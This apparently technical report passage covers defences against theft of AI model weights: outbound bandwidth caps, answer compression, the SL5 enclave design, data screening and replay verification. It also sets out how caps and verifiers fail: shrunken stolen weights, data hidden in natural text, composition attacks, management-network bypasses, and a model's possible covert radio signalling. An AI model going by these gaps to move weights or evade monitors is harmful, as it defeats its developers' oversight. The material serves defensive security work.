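The easiest way to attack the argument for a cap is to add up a large provider's traffic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. Later figures from OpenAI and Google count all the tokens their models process, most of which are probably in users' prompts. The estimates below use a rough guess that a tenth of these tokens are output, and assume that a word is one and a third tokens and a token takes 2 bytes.

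| Provider and date | Reported volume | Estimated output per day | Time to send 2 TB at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2024 | 100 billion words a day | 0.27 TB | 7.5 days |
| OpenAI's service for developers, October 2025 | 8.6 trillion tokens a day | 1.7 TB | 28 hours |
| Google, July 2025 | About 1 quadrillion tokens a month | 6.7 TB | 7 hours |

These figures are more than a year old, and the largest providers probably send out considerably more now. Models have grown too, but much more slowly, so a cap on a large provider's total output would be too loose to protect the weights.

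However, every provider sends its answers from more than one data centre, and each data centre can have its own cap. If Google spread 6.7 terabytes a day evenly over ten sites, each would send 670 gigabytes a day, and copying the reference model from one site would take three days instead of seven hours. This slows a thief who has broken into only one site, but a thief with access to all ten could copy a different tenth of the weights from each and still finish in seven hours.

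Storing the weights in more places also creates more links to control. Anthropic offers its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own service. In its 2025 report, Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent security. The report's examples include audit logs and tests by friendly hackers, but not bandwidth limits. The August commentary also mentions Anthropic's concern that new computing capacity is coming online at providers with uneven security.

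Much of the text a model produces can stay inside the cluster, because a model that reasons before it answers may write thousands of words that the user doesn't need to see. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has by default sent users only summaries of this reasoning. It does so to hinder distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's outputs, but the summaries also reduce outbound traffic.

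The protection a bandwidth limit gives depends as much on the size of the model as on the volume of text served. A smaller model of 100 gigabytes could be copied out through a 1-terabyte-a-day link in 2.4 hours. Providers often serve far more text with their small, cheap models than with their best ones. If both kinds share a link, the cap must be high enough for the small model's text, which leaves the more valuable large model with less protection. A separate link for the largest model, sized only for its own customers, would avoid this.

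### Compressing the answers

A provider can lower the cap without turning customers away by shrinking answers before sending them. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested several ways to do this in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026). Two of the paper's five authors work at Anthropic.

Their basic method uses a small language model as a compressor. A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression technique, turns those probabilities into a short code:

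1. The large model on the high side writes its answer.
2. A small model next to it reads the answer and, at each point, predicts the next token.
3. The encoder spends about −log₂ P bits on a token to which the small model gave probability P. A token predicted with 90 percent confidence costs 0.15 bits, and one given a 1 percent chance costs 6.6.
4. The compressed answer crosses the boundary.
5. An identical small model on the low side makes the same predictions, and the decoder uses them to recover the exact text.

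The owner must be able to accept losing the small model, because a copy of it sits outside the boundary. Both copies must also calculate exactly the same probabilities, since a tiny difference in rounding could garble the rest of an answer.

Ordinary gzip compression reduces most text to about a third of its size. With a language model, Rinberg and colleagues reduced answers to mathematics and programming problems to 7.3 percent of their original size. In tests on real chatbot conversations, they roughly halved the compressed size by giving the small model add-ons trained on particular subjects. They also asked the large model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible. The best result was 3.4 percent of the original size, and the rewriting didn't reduce accuracy.

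The table applies these ratios to a site that sends 1 terabyte of ordinary text a day.

| How the answers leave | Outbound per day | Average rate | Whole model at full capacity | Whole model at 1% of capacity | One tenth at full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 TB | 93 Mbps | 2 days | 200 days | 4.8 hours |
| Gzip | 330 GB | 31 Mbps | 6 days | 1.7 years | 15 hours |
| Small language model | 73 GB | 6.8 Mbps | 27 days | 7.5 years | 2.7 days |
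| Short rewrite, then compressed | 34 GB | 3.1 Mbps | 59 days | 16 years | 5.9 days |

Ordinary text takes about 4 bytes per token. If the provider already packs each token into 2 bytes, as the estimates of daily output assume, the compressed volumes for the same terabyte are twice as large and the times are half as long.

These savings would also be hard to achieve in full in a live service. Chatbots usually display an answer as the model writes it. Compressed to 7.3 percent of its original size, a token takes up about 2.3 bits, but a standard internet packet has at least 40 bytes (320 bits) of headers. Sending each token separately would lose nearly all of the savings, so the provider has to combine many users' answers in one packet. With ten tokens from each of 128 users, the compressed text is roughly 370 bytes, and the headers add about a tenth.

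Short rewrites don't suit some requests, such as those for a program or a contract, where the customer needs the complete text. The ratios also come mostly from mathematics and programming tests, and a small model may predict other kinds of writing less well.

### Ten yes-or-no answers

Rinberg and colleagues also tested a far more extreme method, based on the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the boundary attempts the user's problem and then writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. The large model answers them, and the small model uses the answers to revise its work. The high side can run an identical small model to generate the same questions, so only the ten answers have to cross the boundary, at one bit each.

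If a typical answer is 4 kilobytes, 1 terabyte is 250 million answers. Sending that many in a day at ten bits each would take only 29 kilobits per second. This is close to the 25 kilobits per second in RAND's SL4 example, and copying the reference model at that rate would take more than 17 years.

The method was much less reliable than ordinary compression. Rinberg and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the small model and Claude Opus 4.5 as the large one. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku initially couldn't, the ten answers let Haiku solve 23 to 72 percent on the easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones. The 72 percent figure comes from only 12 problems.

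Some of that improvement didn't come from Opus, since Haiku also rescued problems when it answered its own questions as a control. On one set of school mathematics problems, it rescued 19 percent this way, compared with 23 percent when Opus answered. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, Haiku rescued 11 percent alone and 7 percent with Opus's answers. When Opus also wrote the questions, the rescue rate on programming problems rose from 38 to 52 percent, so Haiku's questions seem to be a large part of the problem. In a real service, Opus would have to send any questions it wrote across the boundary.

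Rinberg and colleagues propose that the service try ten questions first, then a short rewrite, and finally exact compression. The fallbacks determine how low the cap can go. If ten bits were enough for half of all answers and the rest needed exact compression at 7.3 percent, the site would still send out about 37 gigabytes a day. At that rate, sending out the reference model would take 55 days instead of 17 years. The service would also have to recognise which answers were good enough, without reference answers to real users' questions.

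### Smaller copies and the dispute over caps

In experiments on small models, Brown and colleagues found that an attacker who accepts some loss of quality could compress stolen weights by a factor of 16 to 100.

That factor is relative to weights stored at 2 bytes each. The reference model uses 1 byte, so its owner should plan for a copy 8 to 50 times smaller, or 40 to 250 gigabytes. RAND suggests planning for a copy a tenth of the original size, or 200 gigabytes, which is within this range but isn't the worst case. On a link sized for 1 terabyte of text a day, sending the copy would take one to six hours at full capacity. If the provider compressed its answers to 73 gigabytes a day and lowered the cap to match, it would take between 13 hours and 3.4 days. Nobody has shown that a frontier model can be compressed as much as a small one and still work, but it would be risky to rely on a cap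 that is only effective if a thief can't shrink the weights.

RAND's experts disagreed in 2024 over whether output limits work at all, and the calculations suggest that it depends on the cluster. A training cluster that sends out only basic metrics and the short results of 10,000 experiments a day needs about 8 kilobits per second. With a cap of 10 kilobits per second, copying the reference model would take about 51 years, and a copy 50 times smaller would take a year. This leaves a lot of room for error, so the limit fits naturally into a design such as the 2026 SL5 standard, which also caps outbound traffic.

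A public service leaves no such room. Separate links, compression and daily limits can make theft slower and easier to notice, but a thief might still finish in hours or days if the copy is small enough. The cap then mainly supports monitoring, and the owner needs an automatic way to cut the link because a human investigation could take longer than the theft.

Exceptions can undo a bandwidth cap on either kind of cluster. A developer has to send new weights to the sites that serve them, and a network route fast enough for that is also fast enough for a thief to steal them. In 2025, Anthropic said that one of its next steps was to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its security controls, but it didn't specify which controls had them.

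### Secrets too small for a cap

A bandwidth limit does little to protect an encryption key, which is typically 256 bits long. At 51 kilobits per second, the rate at which a full copy of the reference model takes ten years, a key gets out in 5 milliseconds. A strict guard doesn't help much either. If it releases evaluation results that carry 21.3 bits each, 13 of them can hold a key. A stolen key can also expose the weights, because someone who has already stolen an encrypted copy needs only the key to use it. The owner should keep keys in hardware that can use them without revealing them.

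Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model, are nearly as small. A 50-page description of a training method is about 150 kilobytes as plain text and would take 24 seconds to send at the same rate. It can be very valuable. RAND cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief with a year's worth of those improvements could do roughly three times as much with the same hardware.

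RAND identifies 44 ways insights can leak. The experts it consulted considered human spying and exploiting weaknesses in staff and procedures highly practical for attackers at every skill level. Its main recommendation is compartmentalisation, giving each person and system only the knowledge they need. The recommended measures are in addition to those for weights, and at the highest security levels they include restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. In February 2026, Anthropic considered a project to identify its most valuable algorithms and protect them better, but it wasn't one of the two ambitious security projects the company started that spring.

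A cap also can't stop someone from misusing a model on the owner's own servers. An attacker who controls the servers can run the model without the usual safeguards and send out only the answers, which look like any other text. This is less serious than losing the weights, because the attacker loses access when the owner regains control of the servers, but it could go on until someone notices.

A distillation attack doesn't require a break-in, because the transcripts leave as ordinary answers to customers, which the cap has to let through. According to the August commentary, Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it collects about 10,000 transcripts or more and they measurably improve another model at high-risk tasks. At 20 kilobytes each, 10,000 transcripts come to 200 megabytes, which a 93-megabit link carries in 17 seconds.

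## The Weight Enclave in the 2026 SL5 standard

A training cluster can work behind a very slow outbound link only if researchers can do without most of the data the cluster produces. The most detailed public design for this is the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. Security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators contributed to it. The draft, version 0.1, is dated March 2026 and was published as a paper in May. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), updated on June 4, still lists version 0.1, and no later version appears to be public.

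The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It is mainly intended for a company close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it. They therefore allow no publicly accessible systems on the protected network, so the design doesn't have to handle customers' traffic.

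### A research network with enclaves inside it

The outer layer is the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any external network. It can cover several data centres and offices, joined by encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic. Researchers write code and run less sensitive models on this network.

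In the 2026 SL5 standard, Weight Enclaves hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability work take place there. Each enclave occupies a single site, and no network link may join two enclaves, so weights travel between them on encrypted media. Only tested and cryptographically signed software may run inside an enclave, and hardware limits how fast data can leave.

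This means a thief has to cross two boundaries. Stolen weights that get through an enclave's outbound cap arrive on the research network, which is also cut off from the internet. That isolation should stop a remote attacker, but an employee might still carry the data out of the building, since a copy compressed to 40 gigabytes fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

The signing rule extends to the GPUs and other AI processors, which must check a signature before they run any code. This includes operator binaries, the small compiled routines for single operations such as multiplying two matrices. An attacker may still be able to combine approved routines in a harmful order, for example by using one to copy a block of weights and another to write that block into a results file. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and suggest having the processor's firmware check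 the order of operations, or merging routines into larger ones that engineers have verified to be safe in any combination. Today's commercial processors have no such protection, which makes the cap on the enclave's outbound link more important.

The cap limits only what leaves by cable. Electronic equipment also gives off radio signals, and Thiergart and colleagues think an advanced model might be able to use them to communicate secretly. They require shielded racks that weaken these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power.

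### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to know whether 500,000 mathematics problems would improve the reference model. At 4 kilobytes each, the problems total 2 gigabytes. They first go to a staging area, a set of machines physically separate from the internal systems, where software screens them for malicious content.

The 2026 SL5 standard (Thiergart et al.) doesn't specify the equipment that moves screened data into the network. An inward diode would work, but the standard's ban on external connections, read strictly, might exclude it. The alternative is to carry drives by hand. A petabyte of training data would fill 34 30-terabyte drives, which is manageable for a shipment that arrives once per training run.

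Meanwhile, the engineers write the fine-tuning program on the research network and try it on a smaller model. Code doesn't need full human review at this stage, as long as it runs in a confined environment with few privileges. Once the program works, it goes through security testing and signing. Two authorised people must also approve any operation on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian, someone who has passed the company's strictest vetting.

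The signed program then enters the enclave with the problems and trains the model. Another signed program tests the result. The model's full written output could reach 5.6 gigabytes, as in DeepSeek's programming evaluation, and sending it out at 10 kilobits per second would take 52 days. Thiergart and colleagues therefore recommend processing results inside the enclave. The testing program can remove the model's reasoning and combine the scores. If it releases 200 kilobytes of scores and sample answers, the transfer takes less than three minutes at the same rate.

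The protected model could also send out a one-page plan for the next experiment instead of writing all the code itself. Less capable models on the research network would turn the plan into code and run it. A 4-kilobyte plan takes about three seconds to send at 10 kilobits per second. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a similar use for their question-and-answer method, with the strictest limits on the most capable models. In both cases, the weaker model may fail at work that the stronger one could have done.

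### Screening incoming data

The screening rules cover everything an AI model might read, including prompts, source code, configuration files, pictures and sound. The screening software looks for poisoned training examples, which teach a model hidden behaviour, and for jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model ignore its rules. It quarantines suspicious items and any it can't process, and a person then decides what to do with them.

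Even an accurate detector would create a lot of work at the scale of a training dataset. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens contains 15 billion documents. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless document in 10,000 would quarantine 1.5 million. At a minute each, reviewing them would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. The draft allows a company to review only a sample, but it would then have to discard the other flagged documents or leave them in quarantine.

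Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and list the problem among their main open questions. They want companies to record which version of the detector checked each item, so that a better version can check it again later. If the later check flags data already used in training, it is too late to keep that data out, but the company would learn which models might be affected and could test or retrain them.

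If screening fails, the outbound cap still protects the weights but does nothing against sabotage. Screening therefore matters more for the integrity of the research than for the secrecy of the weights.

### Choosing a cap

Thiergart and colleagues tell companies to base the cap on the size of the model and the expected attacker, but they give no number and list the exact threshold as an open question. A company can start with the smallest copy worth stealing and the time it wants the theft to take. At RAND's SL4 rate of about 25 kilobits per second, for instance, a thief who needs only a tenth of the reference model would take two years to steal it. The table shows the protection that several round-number caps would give, including for a copy compressed 50-fold.

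| Outbound cap | Data per day | Whole model (2 TB) | One tenth (200 GB) | Compressed copy (40 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbps | 108 GB | 18.5 days | 1.9 days | 9 hours |
| 1 Mbps | 10.8 GB | 185 days | 18.5 days | 3.7 days |
| 100 kbps | 1.08 GB | 5.1 years | 185 days | 37 days |
| 10 kbps | 108 MB | 51 years | 5.1 years | 1 year |

A cap of 10 megabits per second is too loose for the kind of attacker the draft describes, who might go unnoticed for weeks. Even 1 megabit per second is 40 times the rate in RAND's example for SL4, a lower security level. The second, outer boundary around the research network is a reason to accept a somewhat higher cap than RAND's, but probably not one 40 times as high, because it protects less against insiders.

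Old equipment could enforce some of these limits without special design. The earliest widely used Ethernet over twisted-pair cable runs at 10 megabits per second. A computer's serial port typically reaches about 92 kilobits of data per second, so transferring the whole reference model through one would take five and a half years.

The next table compares three caps with a training programme's data flows. It gives the share of each cap that a continuous flow would use, or the time a single batch would take to send.

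| Flow | 10 Mbps | 1 Mbps | 10 kbps | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training metrics (3.2 kbps) | Under 1% | Under 1% | 32% | Can leave |
| Results of 10,000 experiments a day (4.6 kbps) | Under 1% | Under 1% | 46% | Can leave |
| Hardware readings (437 kbps) | 4% | 44% | Too large | Inside, with summaries sent out |
| Full evaluation text (5.6 GB) | 75 minutes | 12 hours | 52 days | Inside, with scores and samples sent out |
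| Sandbox commands (120 GB a day) | Too large | Too large | Too large | Inside |
| Activations for a million tokens (875 GB) | 8 days | 81 days | 22 years | Inside |
| One set of gradients (4 TB) | 37 days | 1 year | 101 years | Inside |
| One checkpoint (16 TB) | 148 days | 4 years | 406 years | Inside |

A cap of 10 kilobits per second is enough for the metrics and experiment results, with about a fifth of the capacity left over. Raising the cap to 1 megabit per second also allows hardware readings and occasional full transcripts, which are convenient but not essential. The largest flows would need a cap too high to protect the weights.

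Thiergart and colleagues say this approach assumes that the protected model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that a company needs other controls if it isn't. The assumption holds for ordinary training. The metrics and experiment results from a 40-day run total about 3.4 gigabytes, less than a five-hundredth of the size of the reference model. But that is already about a twelfth of the size of the 40-gigabyte compressed copy, so better compression would leave much less room for error.

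### Sandboxes and the signing rule

Reinforcement learning brings two of the draft's rules into conflict. A coding model in training writes and runs millions of short programs, too many to test and sign first, so they can't run inside the enclave. The draft puts experiments conducted by AI models on the research network, but if the training sandboxes were there too, the model's commands would have to leave the enclave under its bandwidth cap. At 120 gigabytes a day, the commands would need about 11 megabits per second.

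If compression shrank the commands to 7.3 percent of their size, the ratio that Rinberg and colleagues reached for mathematics and programming answers, the commands would still need about 0.8 megabits per second, more than 30 times the rate in RAND's SL4 example.

A separate zone for the sandboxes would avoid the problem. Its machines would connect only to the enclave, over a fast link, and they could run unsigned programs without access to the weights. The enclave would have to treat everything they sent back as hostile, but malicious code that escaped from a sandbox could send data to the research network only through the enclave's capped link.

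Parts of this arrangement already exist. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model developer's platform, describes a separate cluster for evaluations in which models write and run code. Its sandboxes have no outbound network access and no route to internal systems. The developer built the cluster to protect its other systems and outside networks from the model, not to prevent theft of the weights, but the same separation could do both.

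### Interpretability research

Interpretability is harder to fit into the design because the activations it studies can be larger than the model. With the dimensions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a study of 2.3 million tokens would produce about 2 terabytes of activations, as much data as the reference model's weights. Thiergart and colleagues put this work inside the enclave because it needs direct access to the weights.

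The analysis can also produce large files. One common method is to train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break activations down into features that people can interpret. For a layer with 7,168 numbers per token, an autoencoder with a million features has about 14 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, the file is 29 gigabytes and would take more than two and a half days to send at 1 megabit per second. It is also a tensor file, so a guard couldn't distinguish it from stolen weights.

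Researchers could keep the autoencoder inside the enclave and query it through a signed program. A typical request might be for the 20 passages that most strongly activate a feature. If each passage is a kilobyte, the answer takes 16 seconds to leave at 10 kilobits per second. About 5,000 such requests a day would use almost the whole cap, so a large team would need a higher cap or shorter answers.

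The ban on interactive coding may be a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. Interpretability researchers often work in notebooks, where they look at one result, change a few lines and try again. In an enclave, they could change the settings of an approved tool, but every new method would need testing and signing. They could first develop the tool on a smaller model outside the enclave, but this works only if that model shows the behaviour they want to study, and some behaviour may appear only in the largest models.

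### Debugging behind the boundary

Engineers can find many faults without the real weights by building a model of the same shape on the research network, filling it with random weights and checking whether the program crashes in the same way. This should reveal most errors in data loading or communication between machines, but it won't help with a sudden jump in loss that occurs only after weeks of training.

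For those faults, the engineers need information from inside the enclave. A complete memory dump from a failed GPU could contain 192 gigabytes, much of it weights. They would have to write a diagnostic program, have it signed, and let it report a few numbers. If the numbers don't explain the fault, they need another program. When each test depends on the result of the last, the approval time slows the work by a factor of

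1 + approval time / running time

A one-hour approval adds 25 percent to the time a four-hour test takes, and a 24-hour approval makes the total seven times as long. The same 24 hours adds only 2.5 percent to a 40-day training run. Isolation therefore mainly slows short, exploratory work, and a laboratory could reduce the delay by automating most of the tests that come before signing.

### The laboratory's use of its own models

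AI companies already use their own models heavily for research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of 2026. The speedup is probably larger now. Companies would lose part of it if a boundary kept their researchers from using the best model, and the draft is meant for companies that depend on such models even more.

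The enclave can still provide a text service to the research network. Suppose an AI agent generates 50 tokens per second, and 90% of them are reasoning that stays inside the enclave. Sending the other five tokens per second takes 80 bits per second at 2 bytes per token. Compression with a small language model would shrink each token from about 4 bytes of text to 2.3 bits, reducing the total to about 12 bits per second.

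| Outbound cap | Agents, with reasoning sent out | Agents, with reasoning kept inside | Agents, with reasoning kept inside and text compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kbps | 12 | 125 | 870 |
| 25 kbps | 31 | 312 | 2,200 |
| 100 kbps | 125 | 1,250 | 8,700 |
| 1 Mbps | 1,250 | 12,500 | 87,000 |

The agents' text would probably determine the cap. A laboratory with a few thousand agents could stay near RAND's SL4 rate if it compressed their output. One with 100,000 would need more than 1 megabit per second unless its strong models sent only plans. Compression also requires a copy of the small language model outside the enclave, which is easy to provide because less sensitive models already run on the research network.

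Keeping the reasoning inside the enclave makes oversight harder. A researcher who suspects that an agent is deceiving its users would want to read its reasoning, and developers also use automatic monitors to check reasoning for signs of deception. The monitors would have to run in the enclave and send out only their alerts, while people with access to the enclave could read the full text.

A year before the draft, Thiergart (2025) said in a talk, *Security*, that it was an open question whether inference could continue at SL5 at all. The draft now provides for inference inside the company. Customers would have to use a less sensitive model on other systems, or the company would have to accept weaker protection for any copy that serves them.

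### Whether a laboratory would accept it

Some people with experience in high-assurance security think that no AI company would ever adopt isolation this strict. They describe clients who ask for very strong protection, reject the only measure that would provide it, and then install something much weaker and treat it as equivalent. They expect AI companies to do the same with RAND's SL5 measures, and doubt that those measures would stop a determined state for as long as two years.

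The Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months if they decide they need it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It doesn't ask them to isolate their research now. Some of the preparation takes years. A chip company has to include the security features in a processor's design before manufacturing, and a data centre is hard to shield after construction. The Institute considers it likely that, on the current path, AI will automate AI research before any company reaches SL5.

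This is a good argument for starting on buildings and chips early, but it doesn't show that a company would use the option. Switching would hurt the company most when competitors were moving fastest. Google DeepMind's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends a lower security level, level 4, for models that could automate AI research. Even for that level, it says that the measures may substantially slow innovation and that the whole industry would have to adopt them.

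Thiergart warned in the talk that government-style compartmentalisation reduces productivity too much to be practical, and that engineers don't want to move to remote data centres in the desert. The draft avoids some of these problems by letting engineers work from a secure office in a city such as San Francisco and share code freely on the research network.

The physical rules remove some of that freedom. Every place with access to the network must be a Red Zone, a windowless area without wireless devices or video calls. Only people with the highest of five vetting levels may enter one unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times. That level is meant for custodians of the weights, but a programmer who never touches an enclave would also need it, or an escort for the whole working day. For a laboratory with hundreds of researchers, this could be a greater burden than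 the cap. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a private company can vet people thoroughly enough without government help.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much these rules would slow research. Anthropic built prototype air-gapped environments to measure the slowdown for its own staff, and these may provide the first good evidence.

### NIST's draft and the February gap analysis

The US government is working on its own standards. NIST scheduled a workshop on AI data centre security for July 22 and 23, 2026. A few days later, it opened a first draft of Special Publication 800-239 for comment until September 25. The draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and notes that AI data centres still lack established security standards.

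Guo and Tomlinson divide a data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management. All contact with the outside goes through the access zone, which has a gateway for users' requests and a separate transfer node for moving large datasets in and out. They add that operators of some high-security centres can limit the speed of the inward and outward gateways. This supports the idea of a cap, but they don't recommend a rate or require hardware to enforce the cap.

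The document's zones also isolate the weights less strictly than an enclave does. The computing zone handles both training and inference, and the storage zone may share models with outside parties. A company could follow this layout and still have a fast route from its weights to the internet. The document is a threat analysis meant to prepare for later guidelines, so stricter rules may follow.

The management zone matters because most servers contain a small extra processor that lets administrators restart or repair them remotely, even when the main system is off. These processors run below the operating system and have their own network. If that network left the enclave by a separate cable, an attacker could use it to bypass the cap. The network must therefore end inside the enclave or pass through the same limited link as everything else.

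The Foundation for American Innovation's February 2026 gap analysis, *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, also treats the management network as one of the most sensitive parts of a training cluster. It finds that widely used security standards rely heavily on inspecting traffic at the edge of a network. But most traffic in a training cluster stays inside, at speeds that conventional inspection may not be able to handle. It also finds that existing standards don't adequately protect checkpoints, even though each one is a portable copy of the model.

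The enclave design encrypts the links between processors, allows only signed code to use them, and limits the total amount of data that can leave. These measures avoid much of the inspection problem because none of them requires a device that can interpret the internal traffic. But they don't show what an attacker is doing inside the enclave, so a company would still need other ways to detect tampering with a training run.

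As an interim solution, the Foundation for American Innovation recommends adding AI-specific rules to NIST's existing catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft in this form, which should make it easier to adopt for companies that already follow the catalogue. To prevent data theft, the catalogue recommends regular exfiltration tests but leaves their frequency to each organisation. Thiergart and colleagues don't set a frequency either, so a company would have to decide how often to check that its cap works.

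## Tests for weights hidden in outbound traffic

An outbound cap can't detect stolen data that replaces part of a genuine answer. The most developed test for such data is replay verification, in which a trusted machine recomputes some of the model's answers and compares them with what the server sent. In experiments on small models, this limited hidden data to less than a tenth of a bit per token. The method works only on outputs that a machine can recompute, which include a model's answers but not, for example, code that a researcher has written.

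### Filtering for unnatural text

In an earlier paper, *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024), Adam Karvonen proposed running all outgoing text through a small language model. The filter would block or flag text with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts it. Weights written out as text would look like gibberish, so their perplexity would be high. The filter could make many mistakes without much harm. Even if the owner let 100 megabytes of flagged text leave every day, sending 2 terabytes that way would take 20,000 days (55 years).

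In the discussion that followed, a critic objected that an attacker who controls the servers also controls which words the model picks. Ordinary language leaves enough choice to hide data in text that reads naturally. The critic thought the small model would be more useful as a compressor, because the compressed size sets a hard limit on how much data can leave. The reply was that a filter still helps if the attacker controls only some of the machines, and that an owner can use both a filter and a compressor. Such a filter can stop crude attempts, but the owner cannot recognise an altered answer that sounds natural without knowing what the model would have written.

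### Recomputing an answer

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for detecting model weights hidden in a language model's answers. The model scores every possible next token, and a random draw then picks one, favouring those with high scores. The computer derives the draw from a starting number called a seed, so the same model, prompt and seed should always produce the same answer. An attacker who hides data in the answer has to change some of its tokens, which then differ from those the seed would produce.

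The check has seven steps:

1. When a request arrives, a trusted server assigns it a random seed and commits to that seed, for example by recording a hash of it. Nobody can then replace it with a more convenient one.
2. The inference server, which the attacker may control, writes the answer.
3. The trusted server logs the prompt, the answer, the seed and the exact versions of the model and software.
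4. A separate verification server picks some of the logged answers at random.
5. It runs each prompt and its complete answer through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the scores at every position in a single pass.
6. It repeats each random draw with the logged seed and compares the resulting token with the one in the answer.
7. If there are too many serious mismatches, the security team investigates.

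The verification server reads the answer instead of writing its own because one different word would change the rest of the text, and almost everything after it would count as a mismatch. A server can also typically read three to ten times as many tokens per second as it can write.

The owner can check a random sample of answers instead of every one. If 1 percent of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one that does, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100.

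### Why honest machines disagree

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it gets 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds their sum to 100, it gets 101, because 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU adds numbers in an order that depends partly on how many requests it is handling, so the same prompt can produce slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. When two tokens are almost tied in the draw, that difference can change which one is chosen.

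*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) measured these disagreements between server and verifier on three open models. With a shared seed, more than 98 percent of tokens matched, and where they didn't, the model usually had only two or three plausible alternatives. The test scores each mismatch by how far the server's token fell behind the verifier's choice. Rounding probably explains a small gap, but a large one needs another explanation. The test is meant to catch providers that serve a cheaper version of a model without saying so. Using 300 tokens, it could almost perfectly identify a copy rounded to four bits.

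The test became less sensitive when the two sides used different equipment. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, honest results from two types of GPU differed too much for the standard test to detect the smallest changes. When both sides used the same GPU type and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect them. A developer would therefore want its verification server to match its inference servers closely.

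Karvonen and colleagues also developed a more sensitive test that compares compressed samples of the model's activations and needs as few as two tokens. However, the inference server must send those samples with the text, and even 0.3 bytes (2.4 bits) per token is far more than anyone could hide in a token under replay. The test is therefore suitable only if the verification server is inside the boundary.

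Neither paper tested speculative decoding, a common speedup in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. The verification server would also have to repeat this process, and for some versions it would need a record of which tokens the large model replaced.

### A limit on what an answer can hide

Rinberg and colleagues calculate how much data could get past the check without having to guess an attacker's method. At each position, they count the tokens that the verification server would accept. If it accepts only one, the attacker has no choice and can send nothing. If it accepts n, the choice carries at most log₂ n bits, so the limit for a whole answer is

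log₂ n₁ + log₂ n₂ + log₂ n₃ + …

with one term for each token.

The tests covered four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, two Llama and two Qwen. Each model answered 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with up to 500 tokens per answer. The check classed a token as safe if rounding could plausibly explain it. It classed any other token as suspicious if it was among the model's highest-scoring choices, and as dangerous if it was not.

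For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hidden data came to less than 0.5 percent of the text's raw capacity, or less than 0.08 bits per token out of about 16. That would slow a thief by a factor of more than 200. The check became slightly less effective with much longer prompts, of up to 12,000 tokens.

The factor of 200 assumes that the thief could otherwise fill every answer with raw data, which even a simple filter would detect. Brown and colleagues cite estimates that natural-looking text can hide up to 5 bits per word, or about 3.8 bits per token. If the thief already has to write natural text, replay verification reduces the exfiltration rate by a factor of about 47.

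The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result: below 10⁻² (one honest token in 100) in the abstract, and 10⁻² percent (one in 10,000) in the body. For 500-token answers, the first rate would mean five false flags per answer and the second about one every 20 answers. The smaller figure is probably correct, since the paper's graphs show the rate in percent.

An example in the paper also mixes up gigabits and gigabytes. It describes a 1-terabyte model and a service that sends out 1,000 gigabits a day, and estimates that replay verification would extend the time needed to steal the model from about one day to more than 200. One terabyte is 8,000 gigabits, so the theft would take 8 days without the check and 1,600 with it. The published times are right for 1,000 gigabytes a day. At that rate, stealing the 2-terabyte reference model would take 2 days without the check and 400 with it.

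### Pooling evidence across answers

An attacker who steals weights slowly may leave too little evidence in any one answer to detect the theft. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) combines weak evidence from many answers while limiting the risk of a false alarm. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the two earlier replay papers.

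Between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers had at least one mismatch, depending on the model, so counting answers with a mismatch isn't enough. The new test looks for mismatches at positions where the verifier's choice won clearly, because rounding is less likely to cause those. It uses seven thresholds for how clear the win has to be. For each model, the researchers set the thresholds with 125 honest answers and used another 125 to estimate how often honest traffic exceeds them.

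The monitor then works like a gambler betting that the server is compromised. For each threshold, it starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after every answer by

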